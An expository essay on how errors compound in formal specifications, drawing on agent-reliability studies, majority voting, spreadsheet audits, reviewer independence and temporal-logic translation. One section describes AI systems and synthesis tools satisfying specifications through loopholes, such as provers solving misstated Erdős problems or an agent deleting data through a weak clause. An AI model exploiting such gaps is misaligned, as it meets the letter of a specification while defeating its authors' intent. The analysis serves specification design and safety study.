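In real agent runs, mistakes cluster strongly. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied 2,518 runs in software engineering, computer use and science. In the first two fields, where every step had a label, a step was 11 to 14 times more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. Some of this clustering probably occurs because errors are common throughout hard tasks.

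For the 300-clause specification, a ratio of 11 to 14 lies between Swain and Guttmann's low and moderate levels of dependence. If the average error rate stays at 1%, P is about 93%, only slightly below the 95.1% for independent errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, calls independent compounding a useful null model but "not an empirically confirmed law", because long runs tend to end either well or very badly.

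Newer models still do worse on longer tasks. In *ExeWorldBench* (2026), which tests whether models can write code for working 3D worlds, GPT-6 Astra's score on 13-step sequences was about a fifth of its score on short ones. Its score fell much less when the model used a coding tool, Codex CLI. The error rate therefore depends on the tools and the task as well as the model.

### Errors that agents correct

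LeCun's third assumption, that errors are never corrected, is the easiest to refute. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) identified 1,403 errors in 1,259 agent runs on websites and desktop programs. The agents corrected 725 of them, or 52%, without help. One agent, for example, typed an airport code into the browser's address bar, then corrected the mistake by reopening the airline's site.

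Rahman and colleagues found less recovery. After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. But the two studies measured different things. Duan and colleagues counted an error as corrected once the agent removed that problem, even if it later failed the task. Rahman and colleagues counted only mistakes that led away from any solution, and counted the agent as having recovered only if it solved the task.

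The formula already accounts for self-correction, because p for a specification counts only the errors left after the author's own corrections. But the longer the work, the larger the share of errors the author has to correct to keep P the same. An author who corrects half the errors in 300 clauses would have to correct 95% of them in 3,000 clauses.

### A million steps without an error

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used the formula to design a system that avoided the failure it predicts for long tasks. Their task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves. At an error rate of one in 1,000 per move, the chance of getting them all right is practically zero.

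The researchers split the task into single moves. For each move they sent the model, GPT-4.1-mini, only the current position, the previous move and the strategy, so earlier text could not mislead it. They asked for each move several times and accepted an answer once it had three more votes than any other. They also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because these were more often wrong.

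If p is the error rate of one vote, all wrong votes agree, and L is the required lead, voting picks the wrong answer with probability

p^L / (p^L + (1 - p)^L)

Reversing every vote in a sequence that ends with the right answer L ahead gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer L ahead. The original has L more right votes than wrong ones, so it is ((1 - p)/p)^L times as likely as the reversed one. With a per-vote error rate p of one in 1,000, requiring a lead of two gives an error rate of about one in a million per move and a 65% chance of at least one error in the whole task. Requiring a lead of three gives an error rate of about one in a billion per move and a chance of about 0.1% of at least one error in the task.

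The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly, which refutes the claim that a small error rate must ruin a long task. It succeeded by lowering p, so the formula still applies. The method also needed errors to be nearly independent between votes. When the researchers tested 10,000 random moves twice, no move was wrong both times. In the full run, one move took 18 rounds of voting, which suggests that even this task had an unusually hard step.

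*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the model o4-mini on Checkers Jumping, a puzzle in which two rows of coloured pieces swap places. The model made almost no errors on most moves but was wrong more than half the time on a few. When it answered each move repeatedly until one answer led by three votes, it solved 76% of puzzles with 11 pieces a side, which take 143 moves, but only 16% with 12 a side, which take 168. If a model gives the same wrong answer to a move 55% of the time and the right answer otherwise, requiring a three-vote lead raises its error rate on that move to 65%. Having the model work out several moves ahead, so that a bad move could show up as a contradiction later, raised success on the larger puzzle to 56%.

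### What carries over to a written specification

When an agent makes a fatal mistake, the task fails and its later steps no longer matter. A wrong clause in a specification doesn't stop the author from writing the rest, and the error remains.

This makes it important to know when an error rate was measured. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) gives a general form of the formula that doesn't need independence. The chance of no failure in N steps is

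(1 - λ₁)(1 - λ₂)…(1 - λ_N)

where λₜ is the chance that the first failure comes at step t, given that there has been none before. For a specification, P therefore depends only on how often authors make errors while everything so far is correct. Suppose that this rate is 1% per clause but rises to 10% after the first error. P is still 95.1% for 300 clauses, but the expected number of wrong clauses rises from 3 to about 21. An analyst who counted them would find an average rate of 7%, and would calculate from it that an error-free specification is practically impossible, when about one in twenty would be.

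The recovery rates of agents apply less well to specifications, because agents get feedback. Rahman and colleagues found that software agents often failed to notice their own mistakes but recovered anyway, using feedback from their environment. Computer-use agents noticed more of their mistakes but had less feedback, and stayed stuck. By contrast, a clause with "auth" and "access" swapped produces no error message. Starting a new conversation with the AI system wouldn't remove the mistake either, since the faulty clause or definition would still be in the document.

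Voting could help where separate drafts of a clause go wrong independently. Requiring a three-vote lead would then cut an error rate of 1% per clause to about one in a million, and P for 300 clauses to 0.03%. The votes would be harder to count than in the Tower of Hanoi, because two formulas can look different but mean the same thing. An ambiguous English requirement is also likely to mislead every draft in the same way, like a hard move in Checkers Jumping. If the model misreads one particular requirement 55% of the time, always in the same way, voting leaves P at 65% or more, even if the other 299 clauses are correct.

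## Does one wrong clause make the whole specification wrong?

The compounding formula counts an artifact as wrong if any of its elements is wrong, but some errors have no effect. A *consequential error* is one that changes what the artifact outputs, permits or forbids. About four in ten spreadsheet errors are not consequential. The share of inconsequential errors is probably smaller in a logical specification. An AI system that searches for the easiest way to satisfy the specification can also make a previously harmless error harmful.

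### Spreadsheet errors that change nothing

In their audit of 25 workbooks, Powell and colleagues corrected the faulty cells for each error and recorded the change in the most important cell that depended on them. Of the 117 errors, 47 made no difference to any number. Sixteen workbooks (64%) contained at least one error, but only 11 (44%) contained one that changed a number.

Often a formula referred to the wrong cell, but that cell held the same value as the right one. Some developers already knew that a formula "wasn't quite right" but kept it because it gave the right answer. Powell and colleagues suggest that harmless errors are more likely to survive until an audit because developers watch the key results and fix errors that affect them.

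Let r be the share of errors that are consequential. An element then has a consequential error with probability pr, and the chance that an artifact has at least one is

P = 1 - (1 - pr)^n

The audit gives an r of 70/117, or about 0.6. For 300 clauses with a 1% error rate, this lowers P from 95.1% to 83.6% and the expected number of consequential errors from 3 to 1.8. P stays above one half as long as r is above about 0.23.

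The value of r depends on how large an effect must be to count. The largest error in the audit changed a figure by over $110 million, but most were much smaller. Of the 70 consequential errors, 66 had a calculable percentage change, and for 47 of those it was under 10%. If only changes of 10% or more count, r is about 0.17 and P for the 300 clauses is 40%.

The formula also assumes that whether one error matters is independent of whether others in the same artifact do. The audit casts some doubt on this. If each error had an independent 60% chance of mattering, about two of the 16 faulty workbooks would have had only harmless errors, but five did. Harmless errors thus seem to cluster, which would make the formula's P slightly too high.

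However, a harmless spreadsheet error may become harmful later. If two cells hold the same value today, a formula that refers to the wrong one still gives the right result, but it will give a wrong one when somebody changes either cell. An r measured on one day's numbers is therefore too low for a spreadsheet that people keep using.

### Clauses that are too strict or too weak

This kind of luck has no real counterpart in logic. A spreadsheet needs to be right only for the numbers people enter, but a clause applies to every possible behaviour of the system. If it wrongly allows or forbids even one behaviour, it differs from the clause the author intended, and the error is harmless only if the rest of the specification compensates for it.

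A specification is a *conjunction* of clauses joined by "and", so adding a clause can rule out more behaviours but can't allow one that another clause forbids. A clause that forbids too much is therefore harder to compensate for than one that forbids too little.

Suppose a system must eventually reply to every alarm:

G(alarm ⇒ F reply)

If the author forgets the F, the clause becomes G(alarm ⇒ reply), which requires a reply at the same moment as the alarm. A system that replies a second later does what the author wanted but violates the specification. No other clause can repair this, so the error changes the specification's meaning unless the other clauses already require instant replies.

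For a clause that is too weak, suppose the author wants to stop unauthenticated agents from deleting data:

G(¬auth ⇒ ¬delete)

But the author writes this instead:

G((¬auth ∧ ¬backup) ⇒ ¬delete)

The written clause forbids deletion only where there is no backup, so by itself it lets an unauthenticated agent delete anything that is backed up. Suppose the specification also contains G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) and G(delete ⇒ access). The second of these means that deleting data always involves accessing it. An unauthenticated agent can't access data, so it can't delete any either, whether or not there is a backup, and the weak clause is harmless.

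Without G(delete ⇒ access), the same weak clause is harmful, because the agent can delete data while "access" stays false. An editor who removes G(delete ⇒ access) because it looks redundant would make an existing error elsewhere in the document harmful. The protection can also fail when both clauses are wrong for the same reason. If the definition of "auth" is faulty, the covering clause fails in the same situations as the clause it is supposed to cover.

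In general, let C be the intended clause, C′ the written one, and R all the other clauses together. The error is harmless if R ∧ C and R ∧ C′ permit the same behaviours. If C′ is too strict, this requires R ∧ C to imply C′. If C′ is too weak, it requires R ∧ C′ to imply C.

A clause can also be wrong in both directions. The swapped clause from the first section, G(¬access ⇒ ¬auth), permits unauthenticated access and also requires access whenever the user is authenticated. Another clause could forbid the unauthenticated access, but none could remove the requirement.

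These cases give a rough formula for r. If a share s of wrong clauses forbid something they should permit, and other clauses cover a share c of the remaining errors, then

r = s + (1 - s)(1 - c)

This treats every overly strict clause as consequential. If half of all wrong clauses are too strict and other clauses cover 40% of the rest, r is 0.8 and P for the 300-clause specification is 91%. An analyst who cares only about dangerous behaviour that the specification lets through would count only the uncovered weak clauses, which gives an r of 0.3 and a P of 59%. The values of s and c are only illustrative.

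The closest real data come from mathematics. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a Google DeepMind collection of problems written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. An audit sorted 14 wrong statements by their effect. Four were impossible to prove, three were weaker than intended, and seven had changed slightly in meaning but were still valid problems and no easier than the originals. Only the first seven matter in a set of test problems, so r is about one half there. In a specification, though, even a slight change in meaning could permit something dangerous.

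Errors that make a statement too strong are easier to notice, because attempts to satisfy it keep failing. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) found that a problem in a widely used test set was unprovable because it was missing a pair of parentheses. *Ax-Prover* (2025) reports that an AI prover exposed another faulty statement by proving its opposite.

But a failure can also mislead. *AI4SLT* (2026), on a project to formalise statistical learning theory, describes three wrong statements that had survived several rounds of checking by an AI agent. The agent kept failing to prove them and proposed increasingly drastic changes to the structure of the proof, until a person constructed counterexamples showing that the statements were wrong. A clause that is too weak doesn't produce even a misleading failure, since systems pass it easily.

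### Clauses that hold trivially

An implication is true whenever its condition is false, so the clause G(alarm ⇒ F reply) holds trivially for a system in which no alarm ever goes off. This is correct if there was never any danger. But if the author misspells the name of the alarm signal, and nothing ever sets the misspelled signal to true, the specification permits the same behaviours with or without the clause. Tools can detect many such clauses, as the next section describes.

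*Formal Conjectures* describes a definition of polynomials with only odd coefficients that mistakenly required every coefficient to be odd, including those beyond the polynomial's highest power. Those coefficients are zero, which is even, so no polynomial met the definition, and any claim about all such polynomials would have been trivially true. The corrected definition requires odd coefficients only up to the highest power.

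A system can also make the condition false itself, for example by disconnecting the alarm. Researchers know this problem well from *reactive synthesis*, in which software automatically builds a controller from a specification in temporal logic. The specification often has the form "assumptions ⇒ guarantees", where the assumptions describe how the controller's environment behaves and the guarantees describe what the controller must do. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (2014) points out that a controller can satisfy such a formula by forcing the environment to break the assumptions. For example, a robot that must deliver parcels as long as a door keeps opening could block the door and deliver nothing.

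Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, report that synthesis tools often produce controllers like this, which are formally correct but don't do what the designer intended. To prevent this, they add a requirement that the controller always leave the environment able to do what the assumptions say it will keep doing. The robot would then have to leave the door free to open.

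Repairing an overly strict specification can create the same weakness. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) describes a hardware specification that no design could meet, because an environment that constantly sent "cancel" would keep the "grant" signal off forever. Adding the assumption G(¬cancel), which means that "cancel" is never sent, makes the specification possible to meet, but it also leaves the design with no requirements to satisfy if a cancel signal ever arrives.

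### Systems that search for the gap

Without any intention to cheat, synthesis tools can find a controller that satisfies the formula by using a gap the designer overlooked. The same can happen when developers train or instruct an AI system to meet a specification. An error in a neglected part of a spreadsheet can stay harmless for years because no process searches for it. But a search for the easiest way to satisfy a specification tends to find a weak clause if exploiting it is easier than doing what its author meant.

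Suppose that 60% of wrong clauses leave a gap, and that an ordinary system has a 10% chance of ever entering any given gap. Then 6% of wrong clauses cause harm, and the chance that at least one of the 300 clauses does so is 16%. If a search finds every gap, the same specification has an 84% chance of causing harm. Repetition has a similar effect even without a search. A system that enters a gap by chance in 1% of its runs has a 95.1% chance of entering it at least once in 300 runs.

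The best-documented cases come from AI systems that prove theorems. A proof checker such as Lean can verify that a proof is valid, but not that the statement being proved matches what its author meant. A faulty statement may be far easier to prove than the intended one, just as a faulty clause in a specification may be easier to satisfy.

The largest count comes from the Erdős problems, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, gave Google DeepMind's AI agent Aletheia 700 of these problems that a website listed as open. Human experts reached a clear verdict on 200 of its answers, judging 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of the 63 answered the question Erdős had meant to ask. The other 50, or 79% of the correct answers, were valid solutions to a different and often trivial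 problem.

The 50 misread or misstated problems were only 7% of the 700, but they accounted for most of the correct answers because the intended problems were so hard. Aletheia answered only about 2% of the other 650 correctly. A solver that succeeds mostly on easy problems therefore disproportionately solves the faulty ones, even if it can't recognise them as faulty.

Most of the 50 cases arose because a technical term had several valid meanings and nobody had told Aletheia which ones the website used. Others came from omissions or copying mistakes, on the website or in Erdős's papers. For problem 75, Aletheia solved a substantial problem that the website had copied accurately, but Erdős's wording in the source paper was flawed, so comparing the statement with its source would not have revealed the error.

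Those problems were in English, but the same thing happens with formal statements. The mathematician John Baez reports that Aristotle, Harmonic's AI prover, found a trivial proof of Erdős problem 480 by exploiting an error in the formal version. Automated provers also regularly try to prove or disprove the statements in the *Formal Conjectures* collection. People who inspect the results mainly find errors in the statements rather than mathematical discoveries. By the time of the paper, contributors had corrected 291 statements, though provers were only one of several ways of finding the errors.

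One missing condition made an early formal version of Erdős problem 728 trivial to solve. The problem is to find whole numbers a, b and n such that a! × b! divides n! × (a + b - n)!, where n! is the product of all whole numbers from 1 to n. The early version required a and b to be larger than a certain fraction of n, and a + b to exceed n by more than a multiple of log n, but it set no upper limit on a + b. If b equals n, both products are a! × n!, so one divides the other, and a only has to be large enough to meet the remaining conditions. The corrected version limits a + b to a little more than n, which rules out this shortcut when n is large.

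*Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that Aristotle first produced a proof when the website's wording was still vague. People then clarified what Erdős probably meant, and another run led to a formal proof of the clarified problem two days after the first announcement.

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus also had to solve some problems twice. Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search*, ran it on 353 formal statements of Erdős problems, and it solved nine. For two of the nine, its first proof used an unintended meaning of "density", the share of whole numbers that belong to a set. The original wording hadn't specified what to do if that share doesn't approach a single value as the numbers grow. Mathematicians changed "density" to "lower density" in one problem and "upper density" in the other, and the system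 proved both again. It also solved a version of a problem by the mathematician Ben Green for real-valued functions, before Green explained that the problem was about complex-valued ones.

Not every faulty statement helps the solver. The formal version of Erdős problem 124 originally contained an unintended extra assumption. Such an assumption makes a theorem weaker, but Aristotle's proof didn't use this one, according to *Formal Conjectures*, so the error didn't affect the result. Similarly, a weak clause in a specification has no effect if the system never does what the clause wrongly allows.

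### How far the comparison with theorem provers goes

The 79% from Aletheia's answers is the share of successful answers that missed the intended question, so it does not estimate r, the share of wrong clauses that have an effect. It also comes from famous open problems, where the intended question is nearly always much harder than a faulty version of it. In a specification, doing what the author meant may be as easy as exploiting a wrong clause. For example, an agent that has no need to delete data gains nothing from a clause that accidentally permits it.

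Other clauses in a specification may also cover a gap in one clause, whereas a theorem has little else to cover it. A prover's whole task is to satisfy the formal statement, but developers may train an AI system for another purpose and use the specification only to check its behaviour afterwards. In that case, a gap matters mainly if the system's task or an attacker leads the system towards the gap.

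The mathematical cases understate the harm that a wrong clause can do. Experts inspected the proofs that AlphaProof Nexus found for the Erdős problems, and a proof of the wrong statement does little damage during that inspection. If an AI agent deletes data through a gap in its specification, the deletion may be the first sign that a clause was wrong. For a system that developers optimise against the specification, r should therefore be the share of wrong clauses whose errors the rest of the specification doesn't cover, even if most of those errors have never caused trouble in ordinary use.

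## How far does checking bring the probability down?

So far, the 1% error rate in the running example has described clauses that only their author has checked. Now suppose that somebody else reviews the specification. The *detection rate*, d, is the share of existing errors that one round of checking finds. If the author correctly repairs every error the reviewer finds, a clause is still wrong only if it was wrong to begin with and the reviewer missed it. The error rate after one review is therefore p(1 - d). If a second reviewer's misses are independent of the first's, the rate falls by the same factor again, and after k reviews it is

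p(1 - d)^k

Putting this rate into the compounding formula gives

P = 1 - (1 - p(1 - d)^k)^n

The table uses a d of 60%, a typical figure for spreadsheet inspection.

| Independent reviews | Error rate per clause | Expected wrong clauses | P |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 3 | 95.1% |
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.2 | 70.0% |
| 2 | 0.16% | 0.48 | 38.1% |
| 3 | 0.064% | 0.19 | 17.5% |
| 4 | 0.026% | 0.08 | 7.4% |
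| 5 | 0.010% | 0.03 | 3.0% |

The first review removes more errors than all the later ones combined, but the second does more to lower the probability that the specification is wrong, because that probability changes little while several errors remain. Getting it below 5% takes two independent reviews at a detection rate of 90%, five at 60% and nineteen at 20%.

### A formula for groups

When Panko cited Lorge and Solomon for the compounding formula, he was borrowing from a paper that used it for a more cheerful purpose. Lorge and Solomon (1955), in *Two Models of Group Behavior in the Solution of Eureka-Type Problems*, wanted to explain why groups solve more puzzles than individuals. Suppose that one person solves a puzzle with probability a, and that k people neither help nor hinder one another. The group fails only if all k fail, so it succeeds with probability

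1 - (1 - a)^k

For reviewers, a is the detection rate, and the formula gives the share of errors that at least one of them finds. A single reviewer can therefore be enough to catch an error, even in a specification that a single wrong clause would make wrong.

Lorge and Solomon tested the formula on a 1932 experiment by Marjorie Shaw, which social scientists often cited as evidence that discussion makes groups better at solving problems. Shaw gave three puzzles to 21 individuals and to five groups of four. In the first, three jealous husbands and their wives had to cross a river. Three of the 21 individuals solved it, so the formula predicts that 46% of groups would, and three of the five did. For the Tower of Hanoi with three discs, the formula predicts that 33% of groups would succeed, and two of the five did. Both results are compatible with the formula, but the result for the missionaries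 and cannibals puzzle is not, because no individual solved it and three groups did.

Five groups are too few for a strong test. Lorge and Solomon proposed a second model, in which a puzzle has two stages and a group succeeds if one member can do the first and another the second. It matched all three results closely, but only because they guessed most of the proportions of people with each ability and chose values that fitted.

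Later experiments mostly found that groups did as well as the simple formula predicts, or worse. Hoppe (1962), in *Individual and Group Memorization and Problem-Solving*, asked individuals, pairs and groups of three to memorise eight nonsense words. The formula was accurate for pairs and slightly overestimated how well groups of three would do. Pairs did considerably worse than predicted on a second task, a hard puzzle with strange rules, apparently because one member took over whether or not they were good at it. Hoppe also describes a 1961 study by Davis in which groups lost time on a wrong answer that satisfied everyone. Reviewers can avoid both problems by working separately and combining their lists afterwards.

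### How many errors reviewers find

Panko reports an average detection rate of 60% across nine spreadsheet experiments with over 1,000 participants, but some errors are much harder to find than others. In one study he cites, fewer than 10% of the experienced developers found each of the three hardest errors, and none found all 14. For people inspecting software on their own, Panko gives a detection rate of 20% to 40% in this paper but 40% to 60% in *Thinking is Bad*. One review of the 300 clauses would leave P at 91% if it caught 20% of the errors and at 70% if it caught 60%.

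How much checking helps depends mostly on the kind of error. Panko gives rough detection rates of 85% to 99% for slips such as typing mistakes, 40% to 60% for wrong formulas, and about zero for errors in the overall model, such as incorrect requirements and omissions. A reviewer of a specification might therefore notice a misspelled signal name but accept a clause that accurately states a wrong requirement.

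Authors are bad at correcting their own work. In the wall experiment, Panko gave most of the students their spreadsheets back, with 20 minutes of instruction on how to find errors. Nineteen of these students had wrong models, and only three repaired them. Twelve changed nothing, and one who began with two errors ended with three. Panko suspected that the same thinking that led a student to make a mistake also kept the student from noticing it later. If we take three in 19 as the detection rate, another check by the author lowers P for the 300 clauses only from 95% to 92%.

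The review formula also assumes that people correct the errors they find. In *An Empirical Study of End-User Behaviour in Spreadsheet Error Detection & Correction*, Bishop and McDaid (2008) watched 13 professionals work on a faulty spreadsheet. One of its formulas referred to the wrong cell on another sheet. 38% of the professionals corrected this error, and another 46% noticed it but replaced it with a different error. Although 84% detected the error, d in the review formula should be 38%.

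Panko's *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) cites evidence that several rounds of testing reduce programmers' error rates from 2%–5% of lines to 0.1%–0.3%. That is roughly the effect of three independent reviews that each catch 60% of the errors present. At these lower rates, a specification with 300 clauses still has a 26% to 59% probability of containing at least one error.

### Reviewers with the same blind spots

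Although dependence between clauses usually lowers P, as explained earlier, dependence between reviewers raises it, because a second reviewer helps only by catching errors the first one missed.

Three experiments measured how many more errors a group of three catches than one person. In *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing*, Panko (1999) had 60 students inspect a spreadsheet with eight planted errors, first alone and then in threes. Bishop and McDaid had 34 students correct a spreadsheet with 42 planted errors alone, then calculated what every possible group of three would have corrected together. Johnson and Tjahjono's experiment, which appears in Panko's 2007 paper, used software. The last two columns apply the results to the 300 clauses.

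| Experiment | One person | Three people, if independent | Three people, measured | P if independent | P from measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreadsheet, 8 errors | 63% | 95% | 83% | 14% | 40% |
| Spreadsheet, 42 errors | 58% | 93% | 81% | 20% | 43% |
| Software | 23% | 54% | 44% | 75% | 81% |

All three groups fell short of the formula. Poor teamwork could explain this in Panko's experiment, where the groups found no new errors in their meetings and one group left out an error that a member had found alone. But it can't explain Bishop and McDaid's result, because their students never met. The students must have tended to miss the same errors.

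The simplest model of this divides errors into two kinds. A share b is invisible to every reviewer, and each reviewer finds any of the others with probability v. The error rate after k reviews is then

p × (b + (1 - b)(1 - v)^k)

Fitting this to the two spreadsheet experiments gives a b of about 16% and 17%, and the software experiment gives 45%. Errors that are very hard to see, but not quite invisible, would also fit the figures, so these values are only a guide to what a few more reviewers could achieve.

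Suppose that a fifth of the errors in the specification are invisible to reviewers, who each find 75% of the rest. The average detection rate is still 60%, so one review leaves P at 70%, as before. But a second review lowers it only to 53% and a third to 47%. Even with unlimited reviewers, the invisible errors leave a rate of 0.2% per clause, so P cannot fall below 45%. A different kind of check would help more than a fourth reviewer. If it found half of the invisible errors, the lower limit would drop to 26%.

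### Independent authors who make the same mistakes

Another kind of check is to have two people write the same thing separately and compare the results. Engineers use this idea in *N-version programming*, in which several teams write the same program and a computer takes the majority answer. This works best when the programs fail independently.

Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one set of requirements for an anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more. The programs were very good, and six never failed, but two or more failed together on 1,255 tests. Shape of Code's *Reliability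 via N-version programming?* (2026) gives the number expected under independence as 127.

About half the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is the same as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. Others checked whether three points lay on a straight line but forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. The programmers had separately misunderstood the same mathematics. Knight and Leveson did not blame the requirements, which an earlier experiment had helped to clean up.

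Comparing two programs can still expose most failures even when the programs don't fail independently. Knight and Leveson's counts imply that when one program failed a test, another chosen at random also failed it about 1.8% of the time. That is 26 times the average failure rate of 0.07%, but comparing the two programs would have exposed about 98% of failures. One unusually bad program produced half of all the failures, and without it the 1.8% could be as high as 4%.

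In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents, using the same requirements but varying the agent, the underlying model and the programming language. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the first 200 tests, and 27 of those made no mistakes in the next million. Two or more programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with 115 expected if their failures were independent. Most of the faulty programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

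Taking the majority answer of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. But over half of the 387 came from one program with 10,469 failures, which any two good programs can outvote. Voting helped much less with the shared mistake. In 121 pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same tests, which is possible only if 16 of the 48 programs had identical failures. So if one program had that fault, another chosen at random had a 32% chance of having it too.

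This lets us estimate the value of a second draft. Let s be the chance that the second author repeats a given error. If people resolve every disagreement correctly, comparing the drafts works like a review with a detection rate of 1 - s. If s is 4%, P for the 300 clauses falls from 95% to 11%. If s is 32%, it falls only to 62%.

Other recent measurements also suggest that AI models are poor at checking one another:

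- Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Majority voting among five programs raised the share of problems solved from 88% to 91%, which is 44% of the gain that independence would give. The gain was less than 30% of that ideal when all the programs came from one model.
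- In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of three models on 568 questions. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, whereas earlier research on human forecasters typically found 0.1 to 0.3.

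*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more strongly correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. An organisation that picks the two best models to write and review its specification may therefore get a less independent review than it expects.

The legal questions also show why disagreement can be more useful than a vote. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. If a person checked every question on which the models disagreed, the only errors missed would be among the 1.6% that all the models got wrong. The drawback is the number of disagreements that person would have to settle.

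### What machines can check in a specification

Software can look for some errors in a formal specification without a second author. The simplest check is for contradictions. A tool searches for a sequence of events that satisfies all the clauses, and if none exists, at least one clause must be wrong.

A specification can pass this check and still be impossible to meet. Take these two clauses:

G(alarm ⇒ F reply)

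G(¬reply)

The first clause requires an eventual reply to every alarm, and the second forbids all replies. Both hold if no alarm ever goes off, so they don't contradict each other. But if the environment controls the alarm, no system can guarantee that both will hold. A *realizability check* finds this problem by treating the specification as a game. At each step, the environment chooses the inputs, such as the alarm, and the system chooses its outputs, such as the reply. The specification is realizable if the system has a strategy that satisfies every clause whatever the environment does.

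Tools can also find clauses that hold trivially. To test the first clause above on a particular system, a tool replaces "F reply" with "false", so that the clause requires that no alarm ever go off. If the system satisfies this stronger version, it satisfies the original without ever having to reply. A person must then decide whether that points to a mistake.

A wrong clause can pass all three checks. The swapped clause from the first section, G(¬access ⇒ ¬auth), is not the requirement its author wanted, but it is free of contradictions. A system that controls its own data access can meet it by accessing data whenever the agent is authenticated. It also does not hold trivially, because it forces the system to do something.

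Comparing the swapped clause with a separately written version would reveal the error. A tool can search for a sequence of events that satisfies one formula but not the other. Here it would find an authenticated agent that accesses no data, which the correct clause permits and the swapped one forbids. If no such sequence exists, the two formulas mean the same thing, even if they look different. Knight and Leveson mention an early project by Ramamoorthy and colleagues that used formal methods to compare two independently written specifications before anyone wrote the programs. They also mention a project in which the same person wrote all three specifications in different languages, so only the notation was independent.

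### Lines that nobody has to read

Machine checking helps most when it removes elements from the count. Suppose an AI system writes a mathematical proof in ten million lines of Lean.

If people had to check those lines, even an error rate of one in a million would leave about ten expected errors, and P would be practically 100%. But Lean rejects any proof with an invalid step, so the lines of the proof no longer count towards n. However long the proof is, people need to confirm only that the final statement is the intended theorem and that its definitions are the standard ones. They also have to trust the checker and the axioms it allows.

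A tool that proves a program meets its specification removes the program's code from the count in the same way. The 300 clauses remain, because the tool proves only that the program satisfies them. Authors who care mainly about a few broad requirements can shorten the list of statements that must be right. Suppose a tool proves that the 300 clauses together guarantee 20 such requirements. A gap in a detailed clause then can't let a system violate any of the 20. If each requirement has a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 18%. The detailed clauses could still be too strict, and the broad requirements might be harder to write.

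No tool can do the last step, which is to compare a clause with what its author meant, because a tool can compare only things that somebody has written down precisely. If the author writes the intention in logic, the result is another clause, which may be wrong for the same reason as the first. Software testers have a similar difficulty, called the *oracle problem*. To know whether a program's output is correct, they need some other source of correct answers. Panko points out that for most complex spreadsheets, the only source is the spreadsheet itself. A tool can help by showing the author examples of what a clause permits and forbids, but the author still has to recognise the wrong ones.

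## What error rate should be assumed for a clause in formal logic?

The 1% in the running example comes from spreadsheets and program code, where most estimates of the error rate fall between 1% and 5%. People who write logic seem to make more mistakes. In two studies of temporal logic, groups of participants got 21% to 66% of their formulas wrong, and several audits of mathematical statements in Lean found errors in 14% to 32% of them. Most of these tasks were harder than writing an ordinary clause, so the figures are too high to use directly, but 1% still seems too low.

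### Turning English into temporal logic

In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) gave people who had already learned temporal logic English sentences about coloured lights or a locomotive, and asked them to translate each into a formula. A class of 57 students got 47% of 285 formulas wrong. Eleven students from the next year's class, who explained their reasoning aloud, also got 47% wrong. Twenty-nine researchers, most of whom worked in formal methods, got 28% of 58 formulas wrong.

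The most common mistake, in about a third of the wrong answers, was leaving out an "always" (G). Without it, G(¬auth ⇒ ¬access) becomes ¬auth ⇒ ¬access, which forbids unauthenticated access only at the first moment. A tool could catch this case by flagging every clause that doesn't begin with "always".

The questions were harder than a typical clause. Students in an earlier round had built up a pool of 87 English sentences to translate, and the researchers reused the ones that had produced the most mistakes. They also asked the students not to use software that would have shown whether a formula meant what they intended.

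Some of the errors were also debatable. "Blue will turn on" can mean that the light is on at some point, or that it switches from off to on. In the class of 57, 18 formulas were correct under a reasonable reading that the researchers had not intended. Accepting them would lower that class's error rate from 47% to about 41%.

Greenman, Prasad and colleagues, in *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, later tested five more groups.

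| Group | People | Formulas | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 22 | 180 | 21% |
| Students of self-programming agents, 2024 | 18 | 180 | 25% |
| Attendees of a research symposium on temporal logic | 24 | 95 | 34% |
| Students of embedded systems, before any lecture on temporal logic | 31 | 62 | 66% |
| Students of embedded systems, after one lecture | 24 | 120 | 63% |

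The first three groups had to translate each sentence twice, once for endless traces and once for traces that stop, so some of their errors came from confusing the two. The symposium attendees probably did worse than the students of self-programming agents because those students had just heard a lecture on traces that stop. The attendees got no such explanation and were asked to finish in 15 minutes.

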